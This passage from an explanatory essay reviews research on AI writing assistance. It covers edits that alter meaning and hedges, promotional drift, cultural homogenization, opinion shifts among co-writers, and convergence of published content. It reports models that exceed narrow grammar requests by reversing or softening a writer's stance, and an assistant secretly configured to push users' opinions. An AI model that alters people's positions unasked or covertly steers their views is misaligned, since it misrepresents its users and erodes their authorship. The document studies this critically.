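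| Revision | Divergence without feedback | Divergence with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Students' own | Not applicable | Mostly 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Models, grammar | 0.19 to 0.28 | 0.32 to 0.48 |
| Models, "minimal" rewrite | About 0.6 | 0.57 to 0.62 |

Without feedback, the grammar edits changed the vocabulary about as much as the students' own revisions did, and they shifted the embeddings much less than the "minimal" rewrites did. The embedding shift for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.04 for grammar edits and 0.35 for "minimal" rewrites. For GPT-5 mini, it was 0.05 and 0.24.

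So the claim that models significantly alter meaning when asked only for grammar edits is based mainly on runs in which the models were also given a request for better content. A plain request for grammar edits has a much smaller effect. It may still change more than it should, because it replaces as many words as the students did when they were adding and cutting whole arguments.

### Distance from a draft

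Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning. "I want to close Sundays" and "It is proposed that Sunday opening should cease" make the same proposal in very different styles, and their embeddings may be some distance apart. Adding "not" to either sentence would reverse the proposal but might move the embedding only slightly. If all three models make prose more formal, essays will move in a common direction on the map even if their claims stay the same.

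Abdulhai and colleagues believe that the common direction includes a shift in opinion towards supporting self-driving cars, based on examples, some of which are hard to explain as changes in style. One student wrote, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America was not ready. The edited reason supports the opposite conclusion. This error would barely affect a vocabulary score, because the model mostly swapped the two sides of a comparison. A count of how many of the 86 essays changed sides would be better evidence than any map.

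Even that count would need care, because students sometimes changed sides too. One student's draft opened with a car crash that injured friends of the student's roommate, then weighed the arguments about self-driving cars. It ended with the student wary of the cars and unwilling to buy one. In the revision, the student argued that society shouldn't popularise them, adding points about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. GPT-5 mini's general revision instead supported their continued development and careful integration.

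Both versions took a firmer position than the draft. The student had worked out what to argue, whereas the model chose a position for the student. That difference is the one that matters for delegated judgment, but measuring how far each version is from the draft can't detect it.

The three models were also among the smaller and cheaper ones their makers offered. Stronger models may follow a narrow instruction more faithfully, so the results shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of language models.

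### Checking claims one at a time

Having people compare individual claims avoids most of the problems with embeddings. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, took claims from scientific papers and had a model rewrite them in five ways researchers commonly request: correcting the grammar, improving the fluency, matching the style of a conference, making the claim more convincing to reviewers, or making it more cautious. They also told the model in each prompt to preserve the underlying meaning. In a separate test, the model inserted a single word into an otherwise unchanged claim.

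Four researchers in language technology then judged whether 282 of the altered claims still meant the same thing, and decided that 81.8% did. The share was lowest, at 74.5%, for claims rewritten to impress reviewers and highest, at 90%, for claims that had gained one decorative word, such as "noteworthy".

This is fairly good news for editing, because the judges checked only the riskier kinds of change. They didn't check the grammar and fluency rewrites, which would probably have done better. There is indirect evidence that those rewrites preserved meaning. Wu and colleagues asked 11 AI models whether a table or figure supported each claim, and correcting the grammar changed the average probability of a "yes" by less than three percentage points in every model. If grammar edits had often changed the claims, the answers should have changed more.

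Nearly one in five of the checked claims changed despite the instruction to preserve meaning. The judges evidently agreed that most edits were faithful, but they often disagreed about which claims had changed. Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, although a measure that handles lopsided labels better gave 0.71.

A low error rate for single claims can also produce a high one for whole documents. Suppose a grammar edit changes the meaning of one claim in 50, and a paper makes 20 claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 survive is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A third of the papers would then contain at least one claim that their authors did not make, even though 98% of all claims came through unharmed. (The error rate is invented, since nobody in these studies measured it for grammar edits.)

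### Hedges gained and lost

A *hedge* is a word or phrase, such as "may", "probably" or "in mice", that limits how far a writer commits to a claim. The student who opposed self-driving cars wrote that they "will be" more of a hindrance than a help. In the grammar edit, GPT-5 mini wrote that they are "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help in the near term". Neither "likely" nor the time limit corrected a grammatical error. The model also recommended continuing careful testing, which the student had not suggested.

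Models remove hedges as well. When Claude Haiku reversed the reason in the sentence about America's readiness, it also dropped the word "perhaps".

Some added hedges are wrong. In one claim that Wu and colleagues used, 46.6% of a study's participants were primary school graduates and 13% were smokers. Asked for a more cautious tone, the model changed these figures to "approximately 46.6%" and "roughly 13%", as though they were estimates. After cautious rewriting, all 11 AI models that checked the claims became more inclined to accept them. This included claims that the evidence contradicted, for which the average probability of acceptance rose by between two and nine percentage points. Accepting a hedged claim more readily is reasonable only if the hedge has weakened the claim in substance.

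Hedges seem to have become rarer in published research, at least in machine learning. *SciZoom* (2026) compares abstracts in that field from before and after language models came into wide use. Words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%, while assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" stayed almost exactly as common.

*SciZoom* treats this asymmetry as a sign that models are removing hedges, arguing that a change in research norms would also have made assertive words more common. That argument isn't very strong, since researchers could qualify their results less without using more assertive words. A before-and-after comparison also can't show whether hedges were already declining. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) addresses that problem by looking for changes in the trend, but still does not attribute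 individual changes to language models.

The measured amount of hedging also depends on which words are counted. *SciZoom* counts "potentially" as a hedge but not "potential", a word that models are known to overuse. If a model changed "this may reduce errors" to "this has the potential to reduce errors", the count would fall by one, but the claim would be about as cautious as before.

Models added hedges to an opinion piece, while hedges were disappearing from abstracts. One possible explanation is that a model moves each text towards what is typical of its genre, which would mean balance in an essay on a public controversy and confidence in a machine-learning abstract. Testing this guess would require the drafts of the abstracts. If it is right, average counts hide much of the effect, because the few hedges a model adds to reckless scientists' abstracts would partly offset those it removes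 from careful scientists' abstracts.

### Promotional language

Promotional language was becoming more common in scientific papers long before chatbots. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted how often 139 promotional words, including "novel", "innovative" and "robust", appeared in the abstracts of 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024. Use of these words grew throughout the period in all 23 fields, and the increase sped up from 2023.

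To see whether AI was involved, Cunningham and colleagues also scored each abstract on its use of 300 words typical of language models. In computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics, they compared the top-scoring quarter of recent papers with the bottom quarter. Promotional words were about 30% more common in the top quarter's abstracts. The difference was modest compared with the ordinary variation between papers, at 0.31 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.51 in medicine.

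This correlation could arise without models adding any promotion. Authors who like to promote their results may also be keener to use AI. The two word lists may overlap in words or meaning, since "groundbreaking" is among the top AI words and also sounds promotional. Some of the promotional words, such as "significant" and "first", also have neutral uses in science. Kousha (2025) notes in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* that word counts may also pick up authors who have merely adopted the style.

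An experiment gives better evidence about cause. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) took 3,000 passages from language-technology papers published in 2022 and had GPT-3.5, the model behind early ChatGPT, improve them. They used prompts that their colleagues and students reported using. Twenty experts then rated 200 pairs of original and revised passages, and overall they found the revised ones more understandable and more exciting.

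The passages reported the same research, so the extra excitement came from the polishing. This doesn't prove that the claims became stronger, because a clear account of a good result may be more exciting than a muddled one. But some of the vocabulary that has spread through the field's papers since ChatGPT does change what a paper claims. Miletić and Falk found that "good" became less common and "comprehensive" more common. An author who calls an evaluation "comprehensive" instead of "good" is claiming that it leaves nothing out, and may not have noticed making that claim.

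### Indian and American writers

Some changes affect how a writer presents her own life without altering any factual claim. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people from India and 58 from the United States, all of whom had lived in one country since birth. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

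The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever a writer paused, up to ten words appeared in grey after the cursor, which the writer could accept by pressing tab. The prompt gave the model the topic but not the writer's country. Its most frequent suggestions for the food and festival tasks included "is pizza because" and "festival is christmas", though it adapted when a writer had already given some Indian context.

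Agarwal and colleagues found that Indian participants accepted 25% of the model's suggestions in an average task, while Americans accepted 19%. About 53% of the characters in the Indians' finished texts came from the model, compared with 42% for the Americans. With the suggestions switched on, the Indians' writing became more like the Americans'. They mentioned more Western things and described their own food and festivals from a Western point of view.

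Someone explaining Diwali to an outsider might call it a festival of lights, which nobody who grew up with it needs to be told. Each such sentence is true, and the writer may be happy with it. But if many people accept the same AI suggestions, accounts of Diwali by people who celebrate it will come to resemble accounts by people who don't. The same kind of shared nudge could shift the average of 10,000 letters, but here it affects culture.

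The experiment is probably not about editing. People who polish a text have already written something, but here the suggestion could arrive before the writer had named a food. Someone who accepted "pizza" let the model supply the answer as well as the words. That counts as at least content on the five levels of help. The participants might still describe the tool as a way to type faster, which is how many email programs and browsers offer it. A model that rewrote finished drafts might have a weaker effect on culture, because the writer would already have chosen the food and the festival, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test that.

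### What second-language writers gain

Suggestions also cut the Indian writers' average time per text by 35%, from 278 seconds to 180. The Americans' time fell by 30%, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that the Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, and suspect that the Indians had to spend more effort adapting the suggestions to their own context.

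The evidence that Indians adapted suggestions more than Americans did is thin. Indians changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. But when the researchers repeatedly resampled the tasks, each percentage varied by four or five points, so a four-point difference means little.

English is a second language for most Indians, although these participants knew it well enough to take paid surveys in it. People who struggle more with English probably have more to gain, and saving time may be the smallest benefit. A reviewer who can't follow a clumsy sentence may reject a sound result. The experts who rated polished passages as more understandable identified a real benefit for the original writers. AI-assisted writing has grown much faster in non-English-speaking countries, which suggests that scientists there value this benefit.

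Polishing can also bring a text closer to what its author meant. Suppose a Korean biologist writes that a drug "must reduce swelling" when she means that it should, and a model corrects the verb. An embedding comparison or a careful judge might record a change of meaning because "should" is weaker than "must", even though the polished version is the accurate one. Comparing a polished text with its draft is only a fair test if the draft says what the writer meant, which is least likely for the writers who need the most help. Abdulhai and colleagues could not ask the students of 2021 which version they preferred, and they recruited only native English speakers for their separate trial of people writing with a model.

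Some of what helps writers may make papers harder to read. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) finds that models push scientific English towards denser wording and simpler sentence structure, and suggests that this could change who can easily write polished prose and who can easily understand it. Cunningham and colleagues also found that abstracts with a strong AI signal scored 25% to 50% lower on a standard readability formula. The formula counts only syllables and sentence length, which explains how experts could find polished passages clearer even though they score lower. Long technical words lower the score without troubling experts, though they might trouble a doctor in Lima who reads English slowly.

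### Whether "mere editing" is a stable category

When the request is narrow, AI editing mostly remains only editing. Models asked to revise a draft's grammar, with no comments on its content, stayed close to the original by most measures. Correcting the grammar of single scientific claims made little difference to whether the evidence seemed to support them.

The category is much less stable for the requests people actually make. Miletić and Falk collected requests from colleagues and students that include "Improve the following" and "Refine grammar, tone, and readability". These leave the model to decide what counts as an improvement, which might include a firmer claim or a more balanced conclusion. They are closer to the "minimal" and "general" instructions in the essay study than to a grammar check, and those instructions produced much larger changes.

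The logs, surveys and disclosures that classify most AI assistance as editing would include requests of both kinds. These sources are reasonable evidence that writers had their own position before they turned to the model, but weaker evidence that the edited text still expresses it.

An edit that turns a user's opposition into "serious trade-offs" changes her position without her asking, which is different from her delegating the judgment. Whether she would object depends on whether she notices the change and can still remember and defend what she thought before she read the model's smoother wording.

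## Whether writers hold and can defend what a model helped them write

Comparing drafts with polished versions shows how a model changed a text, but not whether the writer agrees with the result, dislikes it or has no view about it. Several experiments have questioned people after they wrote with a model.

### An essay on money and happiness

Besides studying edits to old essays, Abdulhai and colleagues ran a trial in which 100 people answered the question "Does money lead to happiness?" All were native English speakers living in the United States, and each earned eight dollars for about 35 minutes' work. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and 55 to write with a chat window for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked.

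The researchers counted 28 of the 55 writers as light users, meaning that they said the model had generated less than 40% of their text and the chat transcript was consistent with that. These 28 included 12 who refused to have the model generate any of the essay. The other 27 writers were heavy users.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used a second model to classify each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative difference, so the two shares could be 17% and 10%, or 68% and 40%.

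Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone. They reported about as much struggle, too, which is a little surprising because handing over the thinking should make writing easier, though a trial this small could miss a moderate difference.

The satisfaction is less surprising, because someone who writes for strangers on a question she didn't choose may be satisfied once the task is over. A library manager who has to answer to her board for a memo about Sunday opening has more reason to mind if it doesn't sound like her.

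### Who chose to lean on the model

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the model-written essays fail to convey what their users think. That follows only if heavy users began with firmer views than the ones they submitted. The questionnaire given before the essay doesn't establish this, because it covered attitudes to AI, confidence in writing and past use of chatbots, but not views on money or happiness.

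Random assignment decided only who had access to the model, so it doesn't fill this gap. People chose how heavily to use it, and someone with no strong opinion about money has more reason to let a model write the essay.

Suppose 40% of people are undecided about the question and always write neutral essays, and the model never changes anyone's position. Of the 45 people writing alone, 18 write neutral essays. Of the 55 with a model, 22 do. If 27 of those 55 become heavy users, including 18 of the 22 neutral writers, then 67% of heavy users write neutral essays. This is a relative increase of 67% over the 40% among people who wrote alone, which almost matches the increase in the real trial even though the model had no effect here.

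Comparing all 55 with all 45 would remove the problem, because people were assigned to those groups at random. In the invented case, the comparison would correctly show 40% in both. If the model caused the whole increase among heavy users, and light users were neutral as often as people who wrote alone, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%. That would be hard to distinguish from chance in a trial of 100 people.

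The model probably caused some of the increase in neutrality. GPT-5 mini rewrote a student's attack on self-driving cars as a discussion of "serious trade-offs", and self-selection among writers can't explain that change. But the trial can't show how much of the neutrality came from the model and how much came from the people who chose to rely on it.

### Whose words and whose reasons

The published transcripts show that a writer can use a model heavily without delegating judgment to it. In one case, the model wrote nearly all the words, but the user stated the thesis and chose the topic of each paragraph. The user asked for an introduction with the thesis that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness, then requested the rest paragraph by paragraph.

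Even here, it is unclear where the thesis came from. The user had begun by asking for ideas, and the model's list included the point that money matters less once people have met their basic needs. The user may have recognised a view they already held, or just picked one from the list.

Another heavy user asked the model for an objective opening, then a shift to a subjective viewpoint, then a passage that did not weaken either. The essay was neutral, as those instructions more or less required.

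One of the light users, by contrast, asked the model how money leads to happiness and eases stress, then wrote the essay in their own words. The essay's main reasons, that money meets basic needs, pays for experiences and brings freedom, all appear in the model's answers. These reasons are common, and the user might have thought of them anyway. But on the five levels of help, this user may have had more help with the argument than the heavy user who supplied a thesis. The researchers' classification doesn't capture this difference because it depends on who generated the text.

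People who used a model lightly rated their essays, including the voice, about the same as people who wrote alone did. People's sense that a text is their own seems to depend more on the words than on where the reasons came from.

*An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* supports the same conclusion. Seventy-seven college students in the United States wrote essays about automation with access to a version of ChatGPT, and the researchers grouped them by the kind of help they mostly requested. The 25 who mostly asked for whole essays or large parts of them felt less ownership of their writing than students who never used ChatGPT. The 16 who mostly asked for help with planning, such as ideas, examples or a structure, did not differ clearly from the non-users.

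The study had only six non-users, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. However, the planners also felt clearly more ownership than the students who asked for whole texts. Some planners had asked ChatGPT what to think about the topic, which leaves less of the reasoning to the student than asking for better phrasing does. A manager who sincerely says that a memo is hers is probably right about who wrote the sentences, but she may be wrong about who did the reasoning.

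### How a request for editing becomes a request for an essay

The student study also recorded every keystroke and paste, so it shows what people did with the model's answers, which chat logs usually can't show. Fifteen of the 77 students submitted essays consisting entirely of text from ChatGPT.

Another student came close, partly through requests that sound like editing, though ChatGPT had written the draft. The 641-word essay took 11 messages, and ChatGPT wrote 87% of it. The student complained that the text gave no hint of its author's perspective, suggested one, and later called the conclusion "a bit too whimsical". The study calls this way of working "vibe writing", after programmers who describe the software they want and let a model write the code.

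This student may not have delegated any judgment. Noticing that an essay lacks a point of view, and giving it one, is an important part of an author's job. Someone who directs a model this closely might defend the essay better than a student who wrote every word in a hurry.

Seven students asked ChatGPT planning questions and pasted its answers straight into their essays. In another case, a student entered an unfinished sentence and received an entire essay, but used only one sentence of it. People who don't set out to have a model write for them sometimes ask for something small and get a finished text, which they can accept or ignore.

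Most students made only one kind of request rather than moving from one kind of help to another. About half sent two messages or fewer, and the researchers put only 16 of the 77 in a mixed group. Twenty students asked for a complete essay with little or no direction of their own, often in their first message, and without first going through an editing phase.

Students who were less confident in their writing asked more often for revision and for help putting their ideas into words, but they did not ask more often for ideas or whole essays. If students had essays generated mainly because they found it hard to write well, the least confident should have done it most. The study suggests that motivation or time pressure may matter more for those requests.

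The proportions don't transfer well to real coursework. The students could win ten dollars in a raffle but received no grade, and the researchers had advertised the study as one about essay writing and ChatGPT. People with nothing at stake may delegate more readily than people who expect questions about their work.

### When the writer's own opinion moves

A writer may also come to believe what the model suggested. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly configured the assistant to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

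People writing about social media with an assistant slanted for or against it were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue the same side in a given sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The average answer moved by 0.22 standard deviations among people with the favourable assistant, and by 0.19 in the opposite direction among those with the critical one.

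These shifts are small. If the answers followed a bell curve, there would be about a 56% chance that a random person from the favourable group was more positive than a random person who wrote alone. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. But each person's assistant was assigned at random, so self-selection can't explain the shifts as it might in the essay trial.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without taking any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, so they were not simply accepting whatever appeared. Those who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant's slant most closely, which suggests that some of them were saving effort. But people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still leaned clearly towards its side.

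The assistant's slant shifted the opinions in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice the shift in the writers' survey answers. The gap may be partly an artefact, since one survey question is a cruder measure than a whole post. It may also mean that some people wrote things they only half believed, in which case the assistant persuaded them less than their posts suggest.

Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Of those who already agreed with it, 10% called the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. These groupings are approximate because Jakesch and colleagues asked about people's earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant had slightly influenced their answers. The researchers waited because they feared that people who stated a view beforehand would feel bound to stick to it.

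It's less clear why opinions moved. The posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, but if good arguments had won people over, the posts should have shifted gradually as the arguments accumulated. One explanation Jakesch and colleagues offer is that people with no firm opinion partly work out what they think from what they find themselves writing. "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

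The experiment shows what a strongly biased assistant can do, and ordinary ones are probably less biased. In early tests, the model tended to follow writers who argued firmly against its assigned view. To keep it arguing for that view, the researchers had to insert a hidden instruction just before the latest sentence each time. An assistant without such an instruction might mostly help people continue in the direction they had already chosen.

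### Whether warnings help

The effect has held up on other subjects. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' expressed views moved towards the assistant's position, both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Many people already have opinions on these subjects, so the effect doesn't seem to be limited to unfamiliar questions.

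The researchers also tried warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, Sterling Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This surprised her because similar warnings have protected people against misinformation.

One possible reason is that a warning about misinformation tells people which claims to distrust, whereas these writers had produced much of the text themselves. Suppose the library manager learns that her assistant favours closing on Sundays. She can discount its next suggestion, but she may have already spent the afternoon building the case for closing and now see it as her own work. If so, warning writers that a tool is biased will help them little, even if warning readers is still useful.

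Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. This may be true of a very close election, but an assistant could change the result only if the shifts in opinion lasted until polling day and widely used tools pushed opinion in the same direction. In 2023, the team was still investigating how long the effects last.

Opinion change of this kind doesn't fit well as either editing or delegated judgment. The writer believes what her text says, so she is its principal in Goffman's full sense, and she may have written most of it. But she might have believed something else if she had used a different assistant. If one model softened 10,000 letters about rural post offices, the writers could still complain, because they would know what they had meant to say. They would have no such reason to complain if the model changed their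 opinions while they wrote, since the letters would match what they now believed.

### What a defence test asks

A defence test checks directly whether a writer understands her own argument by having her recall, explain and justify the text without help. Ratings of voice and survey answers don't show whether she understands it. The table applies the test to a manager whose memo recommends closing the library on Sundays.

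| Task | Example question | What failing may mean | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What did you propose, and how far had visits fallen? | She never read the memo closely, or she has forgotten it | She may have memorised the memo without weighing it |
| Explain | Why does the loss of the bus matter? | She adopted a reason she doesn't understand | She may have worked out the reason after sending the memo |
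| Justify | The job-seekers' club meets on Sundays. Why close anyway? | She never considered who would lose out, or the objection is a good one | She may be good at improvising |

Justification is the most informative of the three because the answer isn't in the memo, but it is also the hardest to mark. A manager who says, "I hadn't thought of the club, and it changes my mind," has failed to defend the proposal but has shown the judgment the board needs from her, and a good examiner would give her credit for it.

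Measuring a writer's cognitive activity while she writes wouldn't show whether she can defend the text, so it is a poor substitute for questioning her about it. Abdulhai and colleagues cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, as evidence of reduced cognitive activity in people who write with AI. But some reduction is likely whenever a tool takes over part of a job, even if that part is only spelling and phrasing.

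### Comparing with people who wrote alone

People also forget what they wrote unaided, particularly if the subject bored them. Suppose a university questions 100 students a fortnight after they wrote essays with a model, and 50 can't defend their main argument. This sounds damning until the university questions another 100 who wrote alone, and 30 of them can't either. The model then accounts for a net increase of 20 failures, provided that the two groups were otherwise alike. (These numbers are invented.)

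Students who choose to have a model write for them may care less about the topic, and so may have remembered less even if they had written the essay themselves. To isolate the model's effect, the university would have to assign access to a model at random and include the results of everyone given access, even those who never used it.

Even then, the net figure could combine opposite effects, because a model can both write about a topic and explain it. It might leave 28 students unable to defend an essay they would otherwise have understood and enable eight to defend one they would otherwise have got wrong, and the difference would still be 20. Separating the two effects would require knowing what the students did with the model, and the keystroke records in the student study would help.

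The test also has to separate understanding from fluency. A biologist who wrote her paper in Korean and had a model translate it into English may stumble when an examiner questions her in English. She would seem to have delegated her judgment, although she had delegated only the wording. Questioning her in Korean would fix this. For nervous writers, supervised written answers might be fairer than an interview.

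### Arguments learned afterwards

An author can borrow an argument and learn to defend it later. Doctoral candidates, for example, normally have time to prepare for the oral examination on their thesis. A good performance shows that the candidate understands the thesis on the day of the examination, but it is weaker evidence of how much she understood when she wrote it or of where the ideas came from.

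Suppose the library manager forwards a model's proposal unread, then spends the evening before the board meeting working out why it might be right. She delegated the judgment when she forwarded the proposal, but she may have made it herself by the time of the vote. Understanding the reasons late is still useful, because she can then reconsider the closure if the bus returns.

But preparing to defend a conclusion is different from assessing it. Because her name is already on the memo, she has a motive to look for reasons that support it and stop when she has enough. An examiner could ask about things she is less likely to have prepared, such as the best case for staying open, the alternatives she rejected, or what evidence would change her mind. Asking without notice, on the day she submits the memo, would leave her less time to rehearse.

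No version of the test would reveal the kind of opinion change that Jakesch and colleagues found. Someone whose view has shifted under a slanted assistant's influence may have reasons for it, believe them and answer objections well. To detect the shift, researchers would need to record people's opinions some weeks before the writing task, so that stating a view didn't commit them to it, then randomly assign them assistants with opposite slants and question everyone afterwards. The two groups might defend opposite conclusions equally well.

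## Whether the content of published writing is converging

If thousands of people take their points from the same few models, their texts should make increasingly similar claims. Researchers can look for this across a whole body of writing, even though asking writers won't reveal whether a model has shifted their opinions.

The style of published writing would converge whether writers used AI only to edit or also delegated judgment to it. Convergence in content is more likely if they delegated judgment. Most measures of similarity combine style and content, which makes convergence in content harder to detect.

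### Same wording or same claim

The table contains two pairs of invented abstracts about libraries.

| Pair | One abstract | The other abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, different claims | "This study offers valuable insights into library use. Our findings underscore the crucial role of opening hours." | "This study offers valuable insights into library use. Our findings underscore the crucial role of bus services." |
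| Different wording, same claim | "We counted visitors at 40 branches. More people came when the doors stayed open later." | "Across 40 municipal libraries, attendance rose with extended evening hours." |

Two abstracts with the same wording could come from teams that reached their own conclusions and had the same model polish the prose. But a literature full of abstracts that make the same claim in different words, such as that libraries attract more people by staying open later, would contain fewer ideas. That could happen if many researchers asked a model what drives library use and wrote up its answer in their own words. It could also happen because the claim is true, since scientists are supposed to converge on true findings.

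### Measuring variety

The commonest measure of variety is the average similarity between pairs of texts. Researchers compare every text in a collection with every other, or take a random sample of pairs, and calculate the mean. Some compare embeddings, and others compare the words directly. The *Jensen–Shannon distance* does the latter. If *P* and *Q* are each word's share of two texts, and *M* is the average of those shares, then, summing over all words,

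distance = √(½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*))

The distance is 0 for texts that use the same words equally often and 1 for texts with no words in common. If one text is half "library" and half "bus", and another is half "library" and half "evening", the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71.

Other researchers measure the spread of topics, for instance by how far papers lie from the centre of their topic on a map of embeddings. Measuring the overlap of arguments takes more work, because someone has to list the reasons in each text and decide which ones are the same. An *effective number*, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), can then summarise the variety of reasons, where *p* is each reason's share of the total. Four equally common reasons give an effective number of 4. If one of them makes up 85% and the other three 5% each, the number falls to about 1.8.

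Only the overlap of arguments measures claims directly. Embeddings are sensitive to style, so the two abstracts about opening hours and bus services would probably score as very similar even if their shared wording came from a model polishing two quite different drafts.

### A test that removes style

A cleaner test would remove style before comparing content. Suppose a city asks its residents every year how to improve the libraries. Researchers could take the same number of replies from each year and reduce each one to a plain list of proposals and reasons. They would group the items that mean the same thing, have people check the groups, and calculate the effective number of reasons before and after residents began using models.

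They would also need a group of residents who never adopted a model, since a well-publicised closure could make everybody write about the same thing. Suppose the effective number falls from 4.0 to 2.5 among adopters and from 4.0 to 3.5 among the rest. The change that adoption might explain is

(2.5 − 4.0) − (3.5 − 4.0) = −1.0

This test could make different reasons look alike, because the language model that extracts them may describe them in the same stock terms. Researchers should first try the extraction on replies they know give different reasons. Identifying who has started using a model is harder, because detectors miss people who put a model's reasons into their own words. It would be better to compare places where people got access to a model at different times.

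### Stories and essays

In laboratory experiments, researchers don't have to find adopters, because they decide who gets a model. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked people to write short stories and gave some of them access to story ideas from a model. Evaluators found the stories by people with this access more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But these stories were more similar to each other than stories by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from the model's ideas but the overall range of stories narrows.

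Those writers received help with content from the start, so we can learn little about editing from the result. It does show that help can improve each text while making the texts less varied as a group, which nobody would notice by judging the stories one at a time.

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) comes closer to the cleaner test. In its experiment, people wrote essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The researchers reduced each essay to about seven key points and compared those instead of the full text. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike by a statistically significant margin. They had the highest median similarity of the three groups on seven of the ten topics, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

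The number of key points didn't differ significantly between the groups, so longer summaries can't explain the result. But style may still have some influence, because the researchers scored similarity by how many words the key points shared in the same order. Two essays that gave the same reason in different words would score low, and two that used the same stock phrase for different reasons would score too high.

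### Rivers of time

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that using different models won't do much to restore variety in the advice people get. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chat logs. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave exactly the same answer when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

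These figures look less striking after a reanalysis of the models' answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72. Answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length, all of which raise their similarity whether or not they contain the same idea.

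Some convergence remains after this correction. When Jiang and colleagues used a setting meant to increase variety, 61% of the pairs they compared had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that only 20% or 32% of pairs with different ideas were that similar, depending on how they sorted the ideas.

They also labelled the ideas directly, without embeddings. When asked for a metaphor involving time, 43 of the models in the original project gave 2,150 answers, 90.2% of which compared time to a river. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% did. This is strong evidence that models favour one idea on this subject, though time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects tested.

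People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might also use the comparison often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this in a small online pilot, but they didn't use the answers because they suspected that models had written most of them. Users can also partly control how often models use the most common idea. Changing the request, for example by telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, reduced that idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

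A model's narrow range of ideas affects published writing only if people take ideas from it. Jiang and colleagues classed about 15% of the open-ended requests in their larger collection as brainstorming, so some people clearly do. The model's tendency to write about rivers would not affect the work of someone who asks it to fix her commas.

### Passages that repeat recent work

Published papers also show signs of convergence. *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compared 300 papers from each year between 2015 and 2025, in each of eight fields, with 3,000 papers in the same field from the preceding five years. These sample sizes were fixed, so growth in the literature could not by itself make the papers look more similar.

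The researchers cut the papers into 160-word passages and looked for matches. They counted two passages as a match only if they had a cosine similarity of at least 0.84, shared six or more substantive terms, and had no author or run of five consecutive words in common. From 2015 to 2020, an average of 0.432% of a paper's text matched recent work. By 2025 the figure was 1.343%, and a quarter of papers contained at least one match. In a second database, the share roughly doubled.

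More than 98% of the text still matched nothing. Because the matched passages might have been similar only in style, Doron-Arad and Mossel had a language model judge which of them expressed essentially the same scientific proposition. It found about 26 such pairs a year between 2015 and 2020, and 139 in 2025.

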